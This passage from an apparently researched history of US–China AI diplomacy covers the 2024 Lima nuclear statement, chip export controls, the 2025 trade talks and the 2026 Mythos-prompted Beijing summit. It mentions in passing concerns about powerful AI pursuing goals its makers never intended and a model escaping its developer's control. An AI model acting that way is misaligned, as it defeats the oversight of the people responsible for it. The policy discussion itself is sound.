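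American policy already went further than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers at least part of early warning and assessment. The Seoul blueprint used similar language. The two presidents agreed on narrower wording in Lima, so China had less to accept and the United States did not have to do anything new.

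The statement also does not cover targeting or the use of AI in conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. The presidents did not define "human control". An officer who confirms a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might be in control under one definition but not under another. In a separate sentence on military AI, the presidents called for prudence but set no limit. In 2026, Bessent claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions in general. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement if a written text ever confirmed it.

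Neither government offered a way to verify compliance. Outsiders can count missile silos from satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer or a program assesses an alarm. Inspectors would need access to each country's most secret systems. The two sides never signed a joint document, so the commitment exists as matching sentences in separate readouts.

Later descriptions have made the agreement sound broader. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2026 that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a term that covers the whole system of sensors, communications and procedures. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes an agreement about decisions to "deploy" the weapons, which can mean merely stationing them. Camp and Bachman write that the presidents agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. All three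 are reasonable shorthand, but a negotiator who relied on any of them would overstate what China had conceded.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the transcript of his briefing in Lima, Sullivan called the principle a place to start. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He distinguished the principle from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States that July. The Lima meeting did not restart them, and Sullivan declined to predict any further steps.

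### Geneva or the leaders?

Some accounts treat the Lima statement as a product of the Geneva channel. Camp and Bachman call it the most significant advance from the official AI discussions, whose results they otherwise describe as modest. The readouts give some support to this view. The White House wrote that the presidents were "building on" a candid and constructive dialogue on AI, and the Chinese spokesperson said "on this basis" after mentioning the same dialogue and the two UN resolutions.

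The day before the Geneva meeting in May, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The talks would have given Chinese officials a chance to hear the request and take it home.

The Geneva talks did not produce an agreement, and the timing makes it hard to give them most of the credit for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Neither Geneva readout mentioned nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the Seoul text four months later, and GZERO Media described months of reported Chinese resistance before Lima. The AI delegations did not meet between Seoul and Lima, so another round of talks did not cause China to change its position.

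Sullivan and Wang were in regular contact that year, and presidents usually announce at their meetings what their advisers have prepared. The near-identical wording of the American and Chinese texts suggests that officials had settled it before the presidents met. When a reporter suggested to Sullivan that he had obviously negotiated the statement ahead of time, he did not dispute it, saying only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He would not explain why China had changed its position since Seoul.

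One plausible motive for Xi, though no official has confirmed it, was to end his dealings with Biden on a cooperative note and show Trump that agreements were possible. The spokesperson wrote that the Lima meeting had focused partly on managing differences during the change of government in Washington, and that Xi was ready to work with Biden and his successor. The sentence on nuclear weapons required no visible change to Chinese forces and no concession on chips by either side, whereas a working-level meeting on AI would have returned to the chip dispute.

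Unofficial talks may also have helped. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the institution's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University explored issues before the two governments had worked out their positions. Human control of nuclear launches may well have been one of those issues. However, Brookings is assessing its own programme, and neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions unofficial talks.

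The evidence best fits a request that American officials made at several levels from the spring onwards, possibly including at Geneva, and that Xi granted in a setting where he could do so personally and without giving up much. The Geneva talks also overlapped with the Sullivan–Wang channel, since both men's offices had sent people there. Sullivan later called Lima "a breaking of the seal" for joint action on AI. That description is fair, but the step came from a meeting of presidents and left the working channel no closer to a second session.

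### The last chip controls of the Biden administration

Xi attacked the American "small yard, high fence" policy by name in his opening remarks in Lima, and Biden defended it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep the controls, and Sullivan told reporters that the policy would last until the end of Biden's term.

On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. Without enough of it, a powerful processor is idle much of the time. The department also restricted 24 more types of chip-making equipment and added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List of firms that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. The next day, China's commerce ministry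 banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, which were meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining restricted computing power through third countries. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying advanced chips.

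The diffusion rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. Developers would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most destinations. This extended the controls from the hardware for making AI to the AI itself, so officials discussing the safety of frontier models would now be discussing goods that one side was forbidden to sell to the other.

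These measures came too late to explain why no second round took place in the autumn. They do show that the Biden administration saw no contradiction between the Lima statement and tighter controls, and did not hold the controls back to protect the talks. China retaliated against the controls in December but did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said. During the transition he advised Trump's team to keep the controls and, as he told the Los Angeles Times, to pick up the AI dialogue.

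## 2025 to early 2026: leader-level trade diplomacy without an AI channel

In January 2025, three days before he left office, Jake Sullivan said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as earlier leaders had done for nuclear weapons. He was giving the incoming administration the same advice in private. He also wanted the new team to coordinate its technology restrictions with allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biden's Nat'l Security Adviser to Trump* (2025).

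Trump's officials did not take up the dialogue. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He was describing political opponents, but the new administration's statements and actions over the following year support his account. Biden's officials had told Trump's team about their last AI measures but had not coordinated with them, Sullivan said in the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*.

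The channel also lost the American officials who had run it. In early April 2025 Trump dismissed David Feith, who had taken over Tarun Chhabra's post at the National Security Council, along with several colleagues. Feith favoured a hard line on China, so the talks would have made little progress under him. But his dismissal, and deep cuts to the council's staff in May, left few people responsible for pursuing the second round.

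In an April 2025 paper for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government lab, Camp and Bachman suggested an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement. Because Trump had said he would like to visit China within his first 100 days, they also proposed putting AI on the agenda of a summit, but he did not go until May 2026.

The US and Chinese governments held five rounds of trade talks from May to October 2025, and then Trump and Xi met in person, so the lapse in AI talks was not due to a lack of contact.

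### DeepSeek and the two national plans

On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released R1, a model with freely downloadable weights that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, a figure that excludes chips, staff and earlier experiments. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

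Opponents of the chip controls thought DeepSeek's R1 proved that Chinese engineers could get around them. Sullivan, in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), replied that DeepSeek's chief executive would name the shortage of computing power as his biggest obstacle. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had copied from its models. All three views implied that China was closer behind than most Americans had assumed, which made it harder to win support in Washington for any proposal for joint caution.

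The release raised morale in China. Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February. At Geneva the Chinese delegation had complained that American rules were holding China back. Chinese diplomats could now also present their country as a supplier of free, capable models to the rest of the world.

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He spoke instead about opportunity, warning that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off and promising that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips. He still wanted international rules, but only if they encouraged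 the technology instead of strangling it.

In his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vance said, without naming China, that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to censor speech, spy on people and rewrite history, and that his government would block such efforts, as Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, took the passage as a warning to the Chinese government at a time when DeepSeek and TikTok dominated the news. The United States then did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries signed, according to the Associated Press (2025). China signed it, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

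The White House published the fuller American text, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. Its web page for the plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. In the accompanying announcement (White House, 2025), Marco Rubio called winning that race "non-negotiable". Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, so he headed the two organisations whose officials had led the American delegation to Geneva.

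One of the plan's three parts covers diplomacy and treats China as an opponent. In it, the White House proposes exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and standards to countries that join "America's AI alliance". It wants American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the bodies that set technical standards. On export controls, it recommends closer checks on smuggling, new limits on components of chip-making machines, and pressure on allies to adopt the same rules. It also wants groups of willing countries to agree on controls, so that the United States need not rely only on "multilateral treaty bodies". This part does not propose talks with the Chinese government.

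Yet the plan treated dangerous AI as a serious problem. It called for the Commerce Department to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. A State Department official in 2024 could have used the same premise to argue for the Geneva talks, since rivals might want to discuss dangerous capabilities that both will soon have. The White House instead concluded that it should test the models at home and keep the lead. The plan's section on responding to AI incidents likewise lists American agencies and companies, but no foreign government to notify.

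In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day earlier Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, but he did not suggest that AI itself needed arms control.

China issued its own plan, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July, three days after the American one. Most of its thirteen points concern development, such as digital infrastructure, open-source software, data, and help for poorer countries, and one covers safety, including risk assessment. The Chinese government also backed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both under the UN. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization,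 probably to be based in that city. He complained about the shortage of chips and worried that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

Neither plan proposes talks between the two governments. The American plan separates allies from adversaries, while the Chinese plan is addressed to all countries. The United States could in principle join Li's organisation, but the administration had just promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so it was not going to join one in Shanghai.

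### From Geneva to Kuala Lumpur

Meanwhile, by mid-April 2025, tariffs were high enough to stop most trade between the two countries. Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had responded with 125% on American goods. China had also begun to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets in products such as cars and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply.

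Sullivan argues in The Wire China that the size of the first American blow, the 145% tariff, shaped everything after it. Biden's chip controls had signalled restraint, he says, and China had retaliated with manageable limits on metals such as gallium and germanium. The tariff signalled no restraint, so the Chinese government felt it had to hit back just as hard, and it now believes it has the upper hand. Sullivan is praising a policy he designed, but rare earths do explain much of the following six months, because American negotiators now urgently needed them from China, and they had nothing to do with AI safety.

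Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in Geneva on 10–11 May 2025, almost a year after the AI delegations had met there. The United States cut its tariffs to 30% and China cut its tariffs to 10%, initially for 90 days. China also promised to lift the retaliatory measures it had taken since early April. They set up the consultation mechanism that they would use for all the later rounds, and issued a joint statement, which the AI delegations had not tried to do. Tariffs suit a joint statement because one government can lower them overnight and the other can check the change at the border.

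The text of the truce mentions neither AI nor chips, but chips came up within a day of its release. The Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. It also warned companies that using advanced chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology group, anywhere in the world could break American law. China's commerce ministry protested that the warning undermined the truce. When rare-earth shipments stayed slow, the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China.

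Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, joined the American team for talks in London on 9–10 June 2025. The two sides agreed to carry out the Geneva trade deal. China would approve rare-earth exports, and the United States would lift the restrictions it had added in May, including those on chip-design software. Successive American governments had insisted that technology controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. The Trump administration now traded some of them, though these were recent controls that it had imposed partly as leverage.

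In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, Trump reversed course in mid-July and pledged to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips there. Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the Geneva and London trade talks, and Lutnick tied its release to rare earths. A week after the reversal, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for tighter enforcement of export controls.

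Bessent and He met in Stockholm on 28–29 July to discuss prolonging the tariff truce, and in August their governments extended it by another 90 days. Bessent also raised China's excess industrial capacity and its purchases of Russian and Iranian oil. Li Qiang had proposed his AI organisation two days before the talks opened, but neither side reported discussing it. The Financial Times reported that American officials had held back new technology controls to avoid disturbing the negotiations.

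Two days after the Stockholm talks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking in chips, and the previous week's Action Plan had recommended exploring such features. The regulator, which had sent officials to the 2024 AI talks, had a plausible question about the safety of an AI technology. It asked a company because there was no longer an official meeting on AI where it could ask the American government.

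The main result of the Madrid talks on 14–15 September 2025 was an outline deal on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service that US law required its owner to sell or close in the United States. A deputy head of China's internet regulator told reporters that the deal could include a licence for TikTok's algorithm. As far as is publicly known, this was the closest the negotiators came to discussing an AI system in 2025, and they were concerned with who would own it.

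Relations over chips were more hostile. Two days before the Madrid meeting, the Commerce Department added 23 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. China opened investigations into American chips the next day. On the second day of the talks, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law.

The truce was close to collapse when negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25–26 October. At the end of September the United States had extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies already subject to them. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that would reach products made in other countries, with case-by-case review of materials intended for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software. The negotiators agreed on a framework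 for shelving most of these measures and threats, along with Chinese purchases of soybeans and cooperation on fentanyl, and left the leaders to approve it.

None of the five agendas, as far as either government described them, included AI risk. The negotiators came from the Treasury, the trade representative's office and the commerce ministries, and they faced a tariff deadline at nearly every meeting. The trade rounds probably also gave Chinese officials a better place to press their main complaint, which was about chip controls. They had objected to the controls at a 2024 meeting on AI risk and got nothing, but in 2025 the Americans were willing to bargain, and Chinese officials could offer rare earths for chips.

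### Busan

Trump and Xi met for about 100 minutes at an air base in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, their first meeting since 2019. The United States halved the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, to 10%, and suspended the new ownership rule for a year. China suspended its October rare-earth controls for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans.

Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip generation at the time. He said China would talk to Nvidia about buying its products, with the United States as a kind of referee.

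The Chinese readout mentions AI once. Xi lists it with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases as fields with good prospects for cooperation, and says the relevant departments should talk more. Like the Chinese account of the Woodside meeting, the readout does not mention AI's risks. The White House published no conventional readout, and its fact sheet of 1 November covers soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and Chinese investigations of American chip companies, but not AI.

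Xi's sentence named no meeting, agency or date. It shows at most that the Chinese government did not mind having AI on a list of subjects for officials to discuss. The American side did not take it up in public. A day or two later, Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization to Asia-Pacific leaders in nearby Gyeongju, at a session Trump did not stay for.

### The H200 licences

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He wrote that Xi had responded positively. The H200 was a generation behind Blackwell, but it had roughly six times the processing performance of the H20 and more than three times the threshold set by the 2023 export controls.

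In mid-January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and Nvidia could not send China more than half the number it sold to American customers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, had long argued for selling American chips to China. He thought that Chinese developers who could buy them would stay dependent on American technology, and that Huawei would lose the revenue it needed to catch up. The Week's *AI* attributes Trump's general approach, including the repeal of Biden's safety orders and the looser chip controls, to Sacks's advice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made much the same argument for selling.

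Sullivan rejects it. He told The Wire China that a lack of computing power was China's biggest problem in frontier AI and that the United States was "solving China's problem for it". He had expected Trump to keep the controls, which Trump's first administration had begun by blocking exports of the most advanced chip-making machines. He also thinks that Trump sees China in economic terms and wants above all to announce sales and a good relationship with Xi. Both Republicans and Democrats in the House supported bills to restrict such exports.

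Chinese officials were slow to accept the offer. Customs officers held up the first H200s in January, and the government told companies to buy them only where necessary before it began to approve some orders. By late February Nvidia had still reported no revenue from these sales. The government wanted its companies to have the chips, but it also wanted them to buy from Huawei.

In 2024 the two sides had rejected a bargain of chips for safety. With this sale, eighteen months after Geneva, the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for money and asked for nothing on AI safety. If the controls had been the only obstacle to the AI talks, the talks should then have become easier to restart, but nothing happened for five more months. The evidence is limited, because the best chips and the machines for making them remained restricted. But it suggests that the talks depended on the American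 government wanting them, as well as on China being less aggrieved.

### Talks without officials

The unofficial dialogues continued throughout. The one between Brookings and Tsinghua University had run for seven years by the summer of 2026. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part, told the Brookings podcast that it rests on mutual interest, not trust. In his view, its advantage is that governments can adopt or drop its ideas with "total deniability" and use long studies that serving officials have no time to write.

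In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, two American participants in another series of meetings described a session in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

The series had taken up AI in about 2018. The Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, the former official said, so the group worked through scenarios to test whether principles would be enough. In one, an algorithm's mistake causes a fictional country's weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. The participants soon saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe the first country's explanation. It would have needed to show beforehand how it tested its weapons, and to agree on how it would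 investigate an accident.

The group therefore turned to practical standards, starting with common definitions. Shanahan found that the two sides had misunderstood each other about what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon until both wrote down their definitions. The group then drafted guidelines for testing, with a section on inquiries after an incident. The inquiries would assure the other country that someone had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. The group planned to discuss AI in chemical and biological warfare next.

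The discussions were not always polite. A Chinese participant once suggested a safety level of 75%, and when the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked, possibly as a joke, whether that meant one dead American.

The American members of the Track 2 dialogue met Pentagon officials before the Thailand session, planned to meet them again afterwards, and talked informally to former colleagues. One participant believed that Biden and Xi would not have taken up AI at Woodside without Track 2 talks, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. Participants have a motive to believe this, and the claim is hard to check. But such a dialogue does depend on officials who are willing to take its ideas to their superiors, and after January 2025 few in Washington were. Track 2 work could preserve definitions and personal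 contacts, but the testing guidelines could bind an army only if a government adopted them.

Scientists also met in Shanghai in July 2025, the day before Li Qiang's speech there. The group, which included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, called for verifiable "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together researchers from China, the United States and other countries.

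Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in Barack Obama's White House and now leads the China centre at Brookings, says seven years of such meetings have taught him to expect "jagged" progress, in which several sessions achieve nothing and then one achieves a lot. He calls the official meeting of 2024 "shambolic" and wants diplomats to agree on an agenda before the next one. Track 2 participants offer roughly this kind of preparation. If he is right about jagged progress, stopping after one disappointing round was a mistake, because a single round is weak evidence of what a series might produce.

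### Calls for a second round

Early in 2026, several people influential in Washington or Beijing called for the official talks to resume. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued for sustained, senior-level diplomacy. He considered Track 2 meetings valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, even if those talks were modest at first. He worried about terrorists with AI-designed weapons, military systems accidentally starting a conflict, market crashes, and a powerful AI pursuing goals its makers never intended.

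He also explained why the Lima sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. Besides Chinese distrust of American proposals, he pointed to Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing would distance China somewhat from its partner. He expected the next steps to be harder than nuclear arms control because inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count missiles, the same model can serve both medicine and war, and private companies build the technology. He saw this difficulty as a reason to start at once.

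On the Chinese side, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for a revival of the Track 1 dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged the two countries to cooperate against catastrophic risks from AI. She had led the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings in its early years. Neither spoke for the government, though Chinese experts rarely use such events to push for something their government opposes.

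The prevailing view in Washington had hardly changed. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said policymakers reasoned that a single winner would take everything and the United States had to speed up. By the time the newspaper published his remarks, a new American model, Mythos, had already led the White House to start discussing a channel with China.

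## April to August 2026: Mythos, the Beijing summit and a restart that slipped

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic began briefing the US government on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An attacker still has to work out how to exploit a flaw, often by combining it with others, and Mythos seemed able to do this quickly too, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Anthropic said software makers had not yet fixed most of the flaws. It limited access to its own researchers, a few partners and security specialists it had vetted.

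Bessent worried most about American banks. He warned that attackers could use AI against them on a large scale and urged the industry to prepare. After meeting the heads of the largest banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses, he advised colleagues that the government should review future AI models before release, the Los Angeles Times reported. Technology companies objected, and in early May the White House sent them a memo promising that any review would be voluntary.

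Until then the administration had mocked the subject. A veteran of the Biden administration's talks said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the briefings had persuaded Trump's officials that the danger was already here. They had changed their minds about hacking in particular. No senior official proposed that American companies stop building such models, and the administration still feared losing a race to China.

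Estimates of China's progress explain why the White House wanted to talk to Beijing as well as protect its own networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind Mythos. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones, Geopolitechs reported. If those estimates were right, criminals might get an equivalent model from China within a year even if they were denied Mythos. Geopolitechs added that American officials also had a commercial motive, because safety reviews would delay American releases and they would want Chinese companies to face similar reviews.

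Chinese engineers saw Mythos partly as a measure of how far behind they were. Many were impressed "to the point of despair", Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times. Chinese companies later announced products they described as similar to Mythos. By July, Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models, according to Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*.

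The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the Beijing think tank whose president had warned of "walls" in 2024, now cited Mythos as evidence that general-purpose AI was advancing fast. In an essay published during Trump's visit, it warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world in finding a way to govern AI. Chinese delegates at Geneva had reportedly treated loss of control as an academic concern. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders now felt more urgency and had more at stake.

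Other Chinese experts thought the new American concern was inconsistent. Some asked why a country without a national AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety. American participants in unofficial talks answered that state laws and general consumer protection rules already applied to AI, according to Geopolitechs.

### Contacts before the summit

On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing, and that the two sides would discuss how to coordinate on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. That month the White House science office also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. The administration continued to invite China to cooperate and to accuse Chinese companies of theft all summer.

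In early May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering recurring talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. The talks might cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source AI tools. On 7 May China's foreign ministry would not confirm the plan. Three days later a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel on AI like those it had with China on other sensitive subjects, but had not decided how formal it should be.

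The Los Angeles Times described these contacts as quiet discussions about an emergency channel, prompted by alarm over Mythos in both capitals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the trade teams were already talking about AI before the leaders met. China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said publicly that the countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggested a broader discussion of safety than the Treasury had announced.

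People in the AI industry advised the administration to seek narrow deals on particular risks, like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, instead of one sweeping agreement. Washington remained divided over whether to talk at all. Semafor found that the split did not follow party lines, that even some supporters of talks were wary of trusting China, and that opponents thought talks could backfire.

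### What each government announced

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the second day Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. He said the United States could hold such discussions because it was in the lead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also attributed China's interest in guardrails to that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He later counted the planned talks on AI protocols among the summit's three most important achievements, along with the results on trade and investment.

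Trump was less definite. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries would agree on guardrails, he said they had discussed it and that it "could be", but that it was hard to propose limits while competing. He then said he wanted some guardrails anyway. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which reproduces the exchange, treats his remarks and Bessent's as informal confirmation of a dialogue the White House had not announced.

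The formal American account of the visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), does not mention AI, which Bessent counted as the third great achievement. It lists two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year.

The Chinese government officially announced the dialogue four days after Trump left. Answering a question from the state broadcaster, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". He said the dialogue was meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He did not mention risk, non-state actors, chairs or dates.

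The two governments described AI differently, much as they had at Woodside. Bessent named a threat and Guo named an institution, but neither named both. The Asia Society took the lack of an American statement as an early sign that the two governments were unequally prepared. Trump's remark about competing suggests he may also have wanted to avoid publishing a promise that critics could say would slow American companies.

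Bessent's focus on non-state actors made agreement easier. As the researchers at Fudan noted, it let the two governments discuss a common enemy without discussing what their own armies and intelligence services might do with AI. But it left out much of what the American delegation had raised in 2024. Protecting models from theft by terrorists would not solve the problem of a model escaping its developer's control.

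Chips caused less trouble than they had at Geneva. Trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had. Reuters reported during the visit that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May, when Fudan researchers published an analysis saying that the Chinese government disliked the American conditions and feared that the required testing would give someone a chance to tamper with the chips.

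### The scholars' agendas

Several Chinese scholars published proposals in the week of the visit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises them. The scholars don't speak for the government, but they influence its internal debate.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and wanted the two sides to work on narrow problems where their interests overlapped. She proposed exchanges on model testing, exercises in which each country rehearses an AI emergency, talks on common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried, among other things, that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

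Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, suggested extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into the United Nations. He also wanted China and the United States to work out detailed methods of assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear forces. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid. Such an agreement would begin to cover early warning and the other work that the Lima statement leaves out. His civilian agenda ranged from runaway AI agents and deepfakes to jobs, climate change and public health.

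Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said the talks should keep to high risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI in nuclear command. She would accept mutual exchanges on safety incidents and testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-review rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

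Bessent had given her grounds for concern. According to the Fudan analysis, he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The analysis interprets this as an ambition to write the global rules. A Chinese official could support all of Bessent's aims against terrorists and still refuse to adopt American rules to achieve them.

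Other Chinese objections concerned verification. Geopolitechs explained that an outsider needs a model's weights, training data and code to check it thoroughly. Without that access, each country would have to take the other's word, but some Chinese experts feared that joint evaluations would become a way to spy on their companies. Some also worried that an exclusive arrangement with Washington would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries, or that Congress or a later president would abandon any deal.

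Xiao and Cai, and many American experts, agreed that the two governments should report incidents to each other, which requires much less trust than inspecting a model. There was less agreement about what else the talks should cover. In July MacCarthy and Schonander advised leaving out export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. That month analysts told Reuters that the Chinese government wanted to discuss Mythos, how the United States would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

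### Why the talks took eighteen weeks to begin

Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. China never confirmed that timetable. On 21 July five people told Reuters the talks would take place in September. Preparations were still "at an initial stage", and one of the sources said Chinese authorities would take another month to decide which officials and ministries to send. The first session took place on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the summit.

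Neither government has explained the delay. The Asia Society gave the most detailed explanation, which it wrote before the session. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that in both countries the people who can test advanced models are usually not the officials with the power to regulate them.

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test the leading companies' models, but it cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

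Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can test the models' hacking ability against a classified standard. Participation is voluntary. The order prompted a contest over who should be in charge, and the National Cyber Director's office and the National Security Agency both claimed a large role. David Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, and the Asia Society was still looking for a successor who could bring industry and the agencies together. Bessent had the president's authority to talk to China, but his small staff had little experience of AI.

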